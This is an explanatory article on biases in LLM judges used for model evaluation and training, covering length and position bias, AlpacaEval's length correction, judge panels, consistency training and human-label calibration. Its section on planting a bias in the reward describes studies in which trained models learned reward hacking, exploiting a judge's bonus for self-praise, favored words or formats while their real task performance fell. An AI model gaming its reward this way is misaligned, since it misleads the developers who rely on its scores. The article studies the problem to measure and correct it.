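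The method estimates the question difficulties once, from all the models together, and then fits the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores. The corrected figures still behave like win rates. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models being compared turns 40% into 60%.

Correcting for answer length reversed some rankings on the live leaderboard. An open model from Snorkel, built on Mistral, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 23.6% for GPT-4, and its answers were almost twice as long. After the correction, GPT-4 led by 38.1% to 30.0%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were shorter still, rose 20 places. The models that fell furthest were open models that had been through preference training, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward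 longer answers.

Agreement with people also improved after the length correction. Across 38 models, the Spearman rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement isn't conclusive (p = 0.07), but it suggests that the correction removed more error than it added.

### What the length correction leaves in

The correction removed nearly all of Mixtral's sensitivity to the prompt, but it helped other models much less. The difference in win rate between the detailed and concise versions fell only from 15.2 percentage points to 12.1 for Claude 2.1, and from 13.8 to 12.2 for the June 2023 GPT-4. The reduction looks larger in log-odds, at about 40% for both, because their corrected win rates are closer to 50%. Some of the remaining difference may reflect real differences in quality, since asking for detail can add useful content and asking for brevity can remove it.

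The same problem affects the interpretation of φ. If a model's longer answers tend to be better, φ includes that improvement as well as the judge's bias. In the choice model, setting the length term to zero then removes both s and the part of q that comes with length. If a model's answers are almost always longer than the opponent's, its score at equal length is also largely an extrapolation.

A developer can also exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were already good and about as long as the opponent's. The regression attributed the bad results to short length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length, although the raw win rate was 3.7%. Adding a penalty on large values of φ, the length coefficient, reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

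Self-preference seems to have mattered less on this leaderboard. The five models tested stayed in the same order when either Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Mistral Large gave itself a 45.5% win rate, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave it 28.2%, but Mistral Large also scored the other models higher. The five models were far enough apart for their order to hold, so the result may not extend to models with closer scores.

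### AlpacaEval in 2026

Researchers sometimes use AlpacaEval's questions with a different judge or opponent. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) changed both and warned that its scores were not comparable with the public leaderboard. It also pointed out that the correlation of 0.98 applies only to the default set-up. Studies that cite this figure to support a different judge therefore rely on a check that no one has done for that judge.

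The public version of AlpacaEval is getting old. In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed the last change to its code as December 2024. The default opponent is a 2023 model, which a much stronger model would beat on most questions, leaving little room to separate the best models. The software's documentation also warns that its judges may favor style over factual accuracy, which a length correction doesn't address.

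### Do the rankings match tests with right answers?

An LLM judge that often decides on style may rank models differently from tests with known answers. Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight leading models on four evaluations. LiveBench and HELM use questions with known answers, Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, and Chatbot Arena uses human votes.

| Evaluations | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
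| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The LLM judge agreed much more closely with human voters than with the tests of knowledge and reasoning. But the human votes also correlated only moderately with those tests, so part of the difference comes from what people like and isn't specific to LLM judges. The sample also has only eight models, so a measured correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

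The researchers then built SOS-Bench, which combines existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with more than 150,000 items, and used it to track models through training. Each model in the table first learned from example answers and then from preferences, using DPO. The figures are the changes in score from DPO.

| Starting data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
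|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The judge's scores rose in all three cases, while knowledge fell slightly. The Magpie model became somewhat better at following instructions and clearly safer, so its gain on Arena-Hard may partly reflect real improvement. The UltraChat model got worse at both knowledge and instruction following, and a developer who looked only at the judge's score would have missed these declines.

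### Is style the reason?

Feuer and colleagues attribute the mismatch to style, but their evidence for this cause is weaker than their evidence for the mismatch. They had four judges rate answers on five criteria as well as overall. Across models, the style ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall scores, but the correlations for completeness (0.96) and correctness (0.88) were also high. In a further analysis of one judge's ratings, style, completeness and correctness largely moved together. The judge may have based several ratings on one general impression of each answer, in which case the correlations don't show which criterion determined the overall score.

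The prompt in this experiment also defined "style" unusually, as varied vocabulary and a friendly, conversational tone, without unnecessary lists or stock introductions. A high style rating was therefore not meant to reward the headings and bullet points that judges favored in other studies.

In a second experiment, the researchers altered all the answers of the DPO-trained Magpie model in one way at a time and measured how much of its Arena-Hard score the model lost with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

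| Change to the answers | Share of score lost |
|---|---|
| More repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| As concise as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

This is better evidence, because the researchers controlled what changed. The judge deducted 13% for a false statement and 63% for brevity, and few users would weight them that way. But the sarcastic version changed nearly every sentence, while the false version changed only one. In the published example, the error is a single bullet point in a long plan for building a chatbot, and a human reader might miss it too. The concise version dropped explanations as well as filler. The experiment establishes that this judge tolerated isolated errors, but comparing its weights for style and truth would require changes of similar size.

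Superficial additions could also lower the score. Adding real but often irrelevant references to a model's answers roughly halved its score, and the judge's output often described the references as unnecessary.

### Models of similar ability

*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) found that closely matched models are the hardest to rank, as expected from the opening example. Developers usually validate automatic benchmarks by comparing their rankings with Chatbot Arena's over a wide range of models, but researchers use the benchmarks to compare models that differ by a couple of points, often two versions of the same model with different training.

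The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.87 means about 93% of pairs are in the same order, and a tau of 0.20 means 60%. The researchers calculated tau for all pairs and then only for pairs whose benchmark scores were close.

| Benchmark | All pairs | Less than 10 points apart | Less than 5 | Less than 2 |
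|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Recent papers typically reported gains of about 2 points on these benchmarks. When two models' scores were that close, the higher score was only slightly better than chance at predicting which model people preferred.

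Length bias can't be the main reason for the fall, because correcting for length didn't help with close pairs. The length-corrected version of AlpacaEval did slightly worse on them than the raw version, although the difference may be chance. Correcting for length can improve the overall ranking, where some models write twice as much as others, without helping to separate two models whose answers are about equally long.

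Ordinary sampling error explains much more. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* gives a standard error of up to 1.9 points for a raw win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 questions. If two evaluations have independent errors of this size, their difference has a standard error of about 2.7 points. With that much error, an unbiased judge would put two models in the right order about 64% of the time if their true win rates differed by 1 point, giving a tau of about 0.29. Testing both models on the same questions reduces the error somewhat, but the human rankings contain errors too.

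The choice of opponent also affects rankings. Xu and colleagues took human votes from Chatbot Arena and ranked models only by their results against one fixed opponent. The tau with the official human ranking ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 depending on the opponent, and was lowest for the version of GPT-4 Turbo that AlpacaEval uses. LLM judge biases cannot explain these differences because no LLM judge was involved. When an opponent beats nearly every model, results against it provide little information about how those models rank relative to each other.

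A larger benchmark would reduce sampling error but not any style bias. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested ten newer models on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-bench, repeating every judgment ten times. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, four to six of the nine pairs of neighboring models were statistically indistinguishable, mostly because there were too few questions. The judge changed about 5% of its verdicts between identical runs, but these changes largely averaged out.

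Switching judges disrupted the results more. Ayyagari listed 15 expected head-to-head results, based for example on a company selling one model as the better version of another. Twelve held in every run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held with every judge. Length could explain one or perhaps two of the seven failures. The study did not test for formatting or tone, so style as a whole could explain more.

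Judges can agree on an incorrect ranking. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) argues that judges can agree because they share preferences for surface features. If every judge favors lists to the same degree, adding more judges, like adding more questions, increases confidence in the biased result.

### From a verdict to a trained model

Developers also train models on judges' verdicts, using them as preference data or as rewards in reinforcement learning. Either way, training makes highly rated answers more likely, so a feature that raises ratings becomes more common whether or not it improves the answers. Researchers call this problem reward hacking, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats length bias as one form of it.

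A small preference in the judge can become a large habit in the trained model. Reinforcement learning, as described earlier, changes an answer's log probability in proportion to its reward. At the best trade-off, the change is reward/β plus a constant, where β is the weight of the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. If a feature earns an extra reward of s and is otherwise unrelated to quality, then:

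**odds of the feature after training = odds before training × e^(s/β)**

With the style advantage of 0.8 from the opening example and a β of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the feature appearing by e^8, or about 3,000, so a feature that was in 1% of answers would end up in 97% of them. Training may stop before it gets that far, but the formula shows the direction of the change and why how common the feature becomes can't be inferred from the size of the bias alone. In an evaluation, the same advantage would raise a 50% win rate to 69%.

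Position bias does less harm in training if each answer appears equally often in each position. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a run in which the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The developers arranged the answers in a ring and had the judge compare each one with the next, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair. Each answer appeared first once and second once. A judge that always picked the second answer would therefore give every answer one win and one loss, and the model would learn nothing from the comparisons instead of learning something false.

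Bias in a judge can also affect training more widely than noise does. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in 814 runs, teaching them either to answer factual questions or to decline. When a judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorized that answer, but the error did not spread to other questions. However, one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the model trained on its verdicts then declined 98% of new questions of that kind. The model's overall accuracy and rate of declining did not reveal the loss. This judge was biased against a topic rather than a style, but a preference for lists or long answers is also systematic.

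### Planting a bias in the reward

The clearest measurements for style come from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or how good the answers really are. The researchers got around this by adding a known bias to the reward:

**biased reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the answer has the chosen feature**

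The ordinary judge scored answers against a list of criteria. A second judge checked only for one feature and gave a bonus when it was present. The feature was either certain words, a particular output format, phrases of blessing, or praise of the answer itself. Qwen3-4B, a small model, was trained with each feature on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medical questions. The two parts of the reward were recorded separately to show whether a rising total came from better answers or from the bonus.

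The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, where the biased reward kept rising while the ordinary score leveled off or fell. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction data and the special format in the medical data, perhaps because the model rarely produced either by chance, so training had little to reinforce.

The timing ranged from step 68 of training to step 478. In the instruction data, the model took up the favored words at about step 116, the format at 301 and self-praise at 478. It took up features sooner if they already tended to occur in good answers. Early in training, the odds that an answer contained the favored words were slightly higher among successful answers than among unsuccessful ones, while the odds of self-praise were only about half as high. Training for quality therefore encouraged the words at first and discouraged self-praise. By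 this reasoning, a model should easily discover length and lists, which often accompany good answers, but the study did not include length.

Once the model had found a feature, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The format spread more slowly, probably because it was harder to produce. When the researchers directly asked the model to use each feature, it managed the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

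The table compares the original model with versions trained with and without the added bias. The first two columns show results on the benchmark closest to each model's training data, and the last two show the same models' results on Arena-Hard.

| Training | Instruction following | Medical questions | Arena-Hard, instruction-trained | Arena-Hard, medical-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
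| No added bias | 33.3 | 47.4 | 8.5 | 10.6 |
| Favored words | 27.3 | 44.4 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| Format | 27.3 | – | 7.0 | – |
| Blessings | – | 43.2 | – | 10.7 |

Every model that exploited a bias did worse on its own task than the model trained without one. Self-praise did the most harm, reducing the medical score from 47.4 to 36.1, well below its level before training. Blessings and favored words removed much of the gain from medical training but left the score slightly above that level.

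The bonus was large, given that the researchers counted an ordinary score above 0.5 as a success, and a judge's natural preference for length or markdown may be weaker and less consistent. The ordinary judge was also an LLM with its own biases, so the "no added bias" runs were biased too. The experiment is strong evidence that a style bias can damage a model through training, but it doesn't show how much damage the biases of existing judges have done.

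Arena-Hard, which relies on an LLM judge, mostly failed to show the damage. The model trained to praise its own answers scored 9.6 points lower on instruction following than the model trained without bias, but 2 points higher on Arena-Hard. With 500 questions and scores this low, a 2-point difference could easily be chance. Even a loss proportional to the one on instruction following would have been only about 2.5 points, so it could easily not have shown up. Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the pairwise judge favored some of the same features that the biased reward had taught. If so, a developer who trains with one LLM judge and checks the result with another could miss the problem.

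## Which corrections work, and what do they leave behind?

The easiest way to correct a biased judge is to show it every pair in both orders and average the results. Unlike changes to attention, this needs no access to the judge's weights. Suppose one answer is better by 0.5 in log-odds and the judge has a bias of b = 1 toward whichever answer comes first. When the better answer comes first, its log-odds of winning are 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so it wins 82% of the time. When it comes second, they are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it wins 38% of the time. The average is 60%, compared with 62% for an unbiased judge.

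Swapping the answers' order and averaging the results keeps the judge's position lean from favoring either answer, but the lean still shrinks the measured gap between them. With a lean of 3, the average would be only 52%. Swapping also doesn't correct style bias, such as the worse answer's style advantage of 0.8 in the second row of the table.

| Win rate of the better answer | Shown first | Shown second | Average | No position lean |
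|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style advantage | 82% | 38% | 60% | 62% |
| Worse answer has a style advantage | 67% | 21% | 44% | 43% |

With the style advantage, the better answer loses most comparisons whether or not the judge has a position lean.

Many evaluations keep a verdict only if the judge gives it in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. In the example without a style advantage, if the two verdicts are independent, the better answer wins 31% of pairs, loses 11% and ties 58%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 60% again. Discarding the ties gives 73%, which is too high, because requiring an answer to win twice doubles the better answer's log-odds from 0.5 to 1. Discarding ties therefore cancels the position lean exactly but exaggerates every other difference, including one caused by style. With the style advantage, the better answer's win rate after discarding ties would fall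 to 35%.

### Prompts and procedures

Soumik compared nine strategies, including a minimal-prompt baseline, on 400 MT-bench pairs with human labels. The main results cover the baseline and four others: swapping the answer order and recording a tie when the two verdicts disagree, scoring each answer on a five-part rubric, reasoning step by step before the verdict, and combining all three. The table shows the percentage of each judge's verdicts that matched the human label.

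| Judge | Minimal prompt | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

With 20 comparisons against the baseline, one or two would be expected to show an improvement by chance. After correction for multiple comparisons, the combined strategy's gains of 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash remain clearly significant. Claude's 7.3-point gain from reasoning alone remains significant in Soumik's regression but not in a simpler paired test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did not reliably benefit from any strategy, although the sample was too small to detect gains below about 4 points.

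Part of the improvement may come from how the judges used ties. People called a tie on 24% of these pairs, and a judge matched them on those pairs only if it also called a tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 17 ties with the minimal prompt and 65 with the combined strategy. Its net gain was 30 pairs, so the extra ties could account for all of it. Claude Sonnet 4 called fewer ties with the combined strategy, 50 instead of 98, so its gain probably comes from picking the right winner on pairs it had called ties.

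Counting ties as errors also explains much of an apparently contradictory result. On 200 LLMBar pairs in which one answer is clearly better, swapping lowered every judge's accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points, and Soumik advises against swapping on such data. When a judge changes its verdict after a swap, one of the two verdicts is right. A single order therefore gets about half of these pairs right, while swapping turns them all into ties, which are scored as errors. If 22% of GPT-4o's verdicts depended on the order, this alone would produce its 11-point loss. With half credit for ties, the loss would largely disappear.

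Reasoning before the verdict did better on LLMBar. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87% and did not lower any other judge's. It also reduced the signed score for markdown from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The combined strategy produced the best agreement on MT-bench but left these two judges' preference for markdown almost unchanged, at +0.73 and +0.74. It may also have made length bias worse. On the padded pairs, Claude's score for the longer answer moved from −0.12 to +0.14, and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28. With only 50 pairs, each shift is uncertain, but four of the five judges moved in the same direction. A strategy can therefore improve a judge's agreement with people without making it less biased.

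Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging them. This directly removes any preference for markdown, but it also removes whatever the formatting contributed to quality and leaves length and tone unchanged.

### Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

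Majority voting can amplify a bias that the judges share. If a style advantage makes each judge pick the worse answer in a pair 62% of the time, and their verdicts are otherwise independent, a majority vote of three judges picks the worse answer 68% of the time, and a majority vote of nine picks it 77% of the time.

Panels work best against biases that differ from judge to judge. If one judge favors its own answers, the others can outvote it, and position biases in opposite directions partly cancel. A preference for markdown is much harder to outvote, since four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred it.

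Errors that judges share also make a panel effectively smaller. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, averaging k judges reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

**k / (1 + (k − 1)r)**

Nine judges that have a correlation of 0.5 with one another are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This prevents several near-copies of one model from deciding the vote. It can't remove a preference that every judge shares, and it may also give less weight to accurate judges, whose outputs can be highly correlated because they are usually right.

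A little human data can help more than additional judges. NUS AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes a test with 14 models judging feedback on code. A regression calibrated on five human-labeled datasets reduced the largest error to 1.2%, about half that of the best 14-model panel. Even with one labeled dataset, the regression beat every way of combining the models' votes.

### Training a judge to be consistent

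Developers can also train a judge to give the same verdict in both orders. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with reinforcement learning, starting from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They built 22,000 pairs in which one answer was known to be worse. For math problems, the worse answer was one with the wrong result. For ordinary requests, an LLM altered the request slightly, and its answer to the altered version was used as the worse one.

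The judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict and earned a reward when it picked the better answer. The researchers tried three versions of this training on an 8B model. In the simplest, the judge saw each pair in one random order. In another, it saw both orders in the same batch. In the strictest, it earned the reward only if it picked the better answer in both orders.

They also trained a pointwise version, which scores each answer separately from 0 to 10 and earns a reward for scoring the better answer higher. This judge can't be affected by the order of the answers, but it can give both the same score. The table counts these ties together with changed verdicts. PPE Correctness is a set of 12,700 pairs with checkable answers. All figures are percentages.

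| Judge | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: flipped or tied | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: flipped or tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| J1 8B, one random order | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| J1 8B, both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| J1 8B, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| J1 70B, both orders | 61.2 | 21.9 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
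| J1 8B, pointwise | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |
| J1 70B, pointwise | 65.0 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 16.6 |

On PPE, training the judge on both orders made no difference to the flip rate, while adding the consistency reward cut it by 8 points. However, the reward did not make the judge more accurate. The share of pairs it got right in both orders rose by about 5 points, but the share it got wrong in both orders also rose, by about 3 points, and its average accuracy over the two orders went from 58.8% to 58.3%. Even the 70B judge, trained on both orders without the consistency reward, changed about a fifth of its verdicts when the order was swapped.

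Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise judge outperforms the pairwise one because it was right in both orders more often. This measure gives no credit for flips or ties. With half credit for ties, the 8B pointwise judge scores 58.5% on PPE, about the same as the pairwise judge's average. On JudgeBench, it still leads the pairwise judge with the consistency reward by about 3 points, but with only 350 pairs, that difference could be due to chance.

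Training may have reduced style bias as well. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors despite differences in style, the trained 8B judge scored 73.4, compared with 54.0 for the prompted Llama 8B. The trained 70B judge scored 82.7, compared with 69.5 for its prompted counterpart. The score depends on both finding errors and resisting style bias, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

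Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, also found training more dependable than prompting. They asked judges whether a response broke a rule, first with that rule alone and then with a larger set that included it. Judges were almost always more lenient with the full set, and the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 found that a response recommending melatonin for a 10-year-old broke a rule on regulated advice, but found no violation when it checked the full set. Prompting for structured reasoning did not reliably help, while further training and clearer rules did.

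### Separating style from quality

Statistical correction leaves the judge unchanged and estimates how much each feature contributed to its verdicts. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) does this with a Bayesian regression, which starts with a range of plausible values for each effect and narrows it using the data. The regression models each score or preference as a combination of effects, such as the quality of the model that wrote the answer, the judge's severity, the answer's length, and whether the judge and the writer belong to the same model family. A researcher can then set the bias effects to zero and predict the resulting verdicts without running the judge again. *Skewed Score*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the same kind of framework.

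When people have graded some of the same answers, the regression can estimate how much more weight the judge gives to length than they do. Without human grades, it runs into a problem that more data can't solve. Xu and colleagues, in their study of fifteen judges, prove that pairwise verdicts alone can't separate a style preference from quality. In the choice model, add δx to the quality of every answer and subtract δ from the style weight s:

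**(q₁ + δx₁) − (q₂ + δx₂) + (s − δ)(x₁ − x₂) = (q₁ − q₂) + s(x₁ − x₂)**

Attributing more of a style's effect to quality and correspondingly less to the judge's bias leaves every verdict exactly as likely as before. If answers with bullet points beat plain ones by 0.8, for example, bullet points might improve quality by 0.8, the judge might have a style bias of 0.8, or each might contribute 0.4. Increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold provided no information about the split. Position bias doesn't have this problem, because swapping the order of the answers separates it from quality.

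A regression still gives a value for s, but that value depends on an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to the style feature. Length-controlled win rates rely on a similar assumption, that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

The correction works well when the assumption is true. In the answers about the Moon, where padding was unrelated to accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B identified 50% of the best answers before correction and 82% after. Averaged over the five judges with the clearest length bias, the share rose from 61% to 85%, while a majority vote over both orders left it at 61%. On SummEval, where longer summaries tend to be better, the correction lowered the share from 52% to 43%.

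In simulations, the correction did harm once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. Researchers can't check this correlation from the verdicts alone, but Xu and colleagues propose two ways to get the missing information.

**Trusted labels.** A researcher obtains reliable verdicts on a few pairs and applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With 40 labels, this rule applied the correction in 59% of the cases where it would have helped, which raised the share of the best answers found to 76%. With 10 or more labels, it never applied the correction where length was a real sign of quality, but the test covered only 60 sets of answers, so the true rate of this error could be as high as 6%. The labels can come from people or from a stronger judge,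 but labels from a judge with the same bias toward long answers would support the wrong ranking.

**Paired versions.** A researcher writes a terse and an elaborate version of each answer and has the judge compare the two, along with the other pairs. Both versions have the same content, so their quality cancels out and the verdict depends only on s and the position lean. Forty such answers were enough to estimate s clearly, and more answers made the estimate more precise.

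The paired design still assumes that the two versions are equally good. If readers find the elaborate version clearer, the design counts that advantage as bias. It measures how much a feature affects a judge's verdicts, but evidence from readers is needed to establish how much the feature should affect them.

Human labels solve the problem more directly. Fitting a correction for length and formatting to these labels raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 58% to 86% on one adversarial subset of LLMBar. On the natural pairs, where length was a fair guide to quality, accuracy fell only from 94% to 93%.

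### Combining judges with a few human comparisons

Human comparisons are expensive, so it makes sense to use them to adjust a much larger set of LLM verdicts. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, do this in three steps:

1. Estimate each judge's position lean and its scores for the models, using the choice model without a style term.
2. Find the pattern of scores that the judges have in common.
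3. Use the human comparisons to adjust this common pattern, and give it less weight if it predicts human choices poorly.

The first step avoids a problem with averaging the two orders. Suppose three models have qualities of 2, 1 and 0, and the judge has a lean of 2. The averaged win rates imply a gap of 0.45 between neighboring models, so the gap between the best and the worst should be 0.90. But their averaged win rate implies 1.05, so no single set of scores fits all three results. Estimating the lean separately recovers the correct gaps of 1, 1 and 2.

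If a judge's lean toward the first answer adds a constant b to that answer's log-odds, a researcher can estimate b without swapping every pair. Suppose the judge sees model A before B, B before C, and A before C. Without a lean, A's log-odds against B plus B's against C would equal A's against C. With the lean, the sum contains b twice and A's log-odds against C contain it once, so the difference is b. This doesn't work if every model faces the same opponent and the opponent always comes first, because the lean then can't be distinguished from the opponent's quality.

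The third step needs fewer human labels because it estimates fewer quantities. Ranking N models from n human comparisons alone requires estimating N − 1 scores and has an expected error of about (N − 1)/(2n), measured as extra log loss when predicting human choices. If human preferences follow the judges' common pattern exactly, only one quantity has to be estimated, and the error falls to 1/(2n). For 20 models and 400 comparisons, these errors are 0.024 and 0.001.

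If people and judges differ, the mismatch adds an error that doesn't shrink as human data accumulate. In the same example, relying on the judges is better only if the mismatch is below 0.0225. With 4,000 human comparisons, it must be below 0.00225. This is why DIAL can shift weight towards the human data.

Cai and colleagues tested DIAL with 21 judges on three benchmarks. When the judges saw 95% of pairs in one fixed order, a ranking that ignored order became much worse, while DIAL remained stable. On Chatbot Arena, DIAL agreed well with the human ranking even when it used few human comparisons. With human data alone, the researchers needed 800 comparisons to fit a ranking in every trial.

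DIAL has no separate term for style. If all the judges favor lists, that preference becomes part of their common pattern. In the simplest version, the human comparisons can only rescale this pattern, so they can't change the models' ranking except by reversing it completely. The adaptive version can correct the ranking, but only as far as the human data allow. The method also assumes that a judge has the same position bias on every pair, whereas Shi and colleagues found that this bias can change with the task.

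### How many human labels can a judge save?

One way to correct a judge's scores without making assumptions about style is to measure its overall error on a human-labeled sample and subtract it. Suppose a judge approves 70% of a model's answers on a large test. On a sample of 200 answers that people have also graded, the judge approves 72% and people approve 64%. The judge's approval rate is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 62%. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, and the estimate is unbiased whatever caused the judge's errors.

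Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove how much such methods can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. Even with unlimited LLM verdicts, n human labels are worth at most this many:

**n / (1 − ρ²)**

Suppose the judge agrees with the correct verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, so using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

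In practice, the judge may save fewer labels. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge recognizes right and wrong answers with 90% accuracy. Then ρ² is 0.39, so 100 human labels with the judge are worth 164 without it, a saving of 39%. High agreement means less here because most answers are right, so a judge that approved everything would also agree 90% of the time.

The proof assumes that the correct verdict is a yes or no, the method is unbiased, and the human-labeled answers are a random sample. The cap of one half also requires that the judge be no better at judging than the model is at the task. Judging is sometimes much easier than doing the task, and then a judge can save more labels. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, for example, the cap rises to three quarters. Dorner and colleagues checked the savings on MMLU and MT-bench and found that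 they stayed below half except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings somewhat, but they still stayed below half when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

The cap doesn't directly cover two closely matched chatbots, because a chatbot that wins 50% of comparisons has a score of 0.5, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The formula still applies. If the judge is equally accurate whichever chatbot is better, ρ² = (2a − 1)², where a is its rate of agreement with people. At 80% agreement, using the judge saves 36% of the human labels, and it saves more than half only when agreement exceeds about 85%.

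DIAL seems to save far more, but this doesn't contradict the proof, because the extra savings come from assuming that human preferences resemble the judges' common pattern. If they don't, DIAL's results can be biased.

Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with 90% agreement can still overestimate or underestimate a model's score by as much as 10 points. If it overestimates one model and underestimates another, it can reverse their order even when their true scores are almost 20 points apart. Correcting each model's score separately prevents this, but it requires human labels for every model.

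### Auditing a new judge

These results suggest a short procedure for checking a judge before relying on it:

1. **Fix the set-up.** Record the model version, the prompt, the reasoning setting and the rule for ties, since a change to any of them can change the biases.
2. **Measure noise.** Run the same 100 or so prompts three times each and count how often the verdict changes.
3. **Swap the order.** Use about 200 pairs of different answers that are close in quality and come from the task itself. Report how often the judge picks the first position both times and the second position both times.
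4. **Vary the style.** Make paired versions of about 100 answers, plain and formatted, or terse and padded, and have the judge compare them in both orders. Ask several readers to compare the same versions, so that a useful improvement doesn't count as bias.
5. **Compare with people.** Have people judge a random sample of real pairs from every model under evaluation. Check whether the judge's disagreements with them follow length, formatting or authorship, and calculate its error for each model separately.
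6. **Correct and repeat.** Choose a correction for each bias found, then run the tests again on new pairs.

With 200 pairs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large bias but too large to rank two models that are 2 points apart. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides a ready-made tool for testing judges.

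*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's October 2026 guidance recommends running the judge repeatedly to measure stability, comparing it with human experts, and using several judges. The first two match steps 2 and 5 above. For the human comparison, Google recommends a measure that corrects for chance agreement. This is a useful addition because, if 95% of the answers are acceptable, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 95% of the time but scores zero on such a measure.

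Google also suggests giving each criterion, such as accuracy or tone, to a separate judge, so that good formatting doesn't raise the score for accuracy. This suggestion gets some support from the finding that judges are more lenient when they check many rules at once, although stricter verdicts aren't always more accurate.

The guidance warns about position and length bias, but the three parts, as Lagonsin describes them, include neither an order swap nor a test with edited answers. A stability check would miss a highly repeatable position bias like Qwen 3 8B's, and checking whether several judges agree would miss a preference for markdown that they share.
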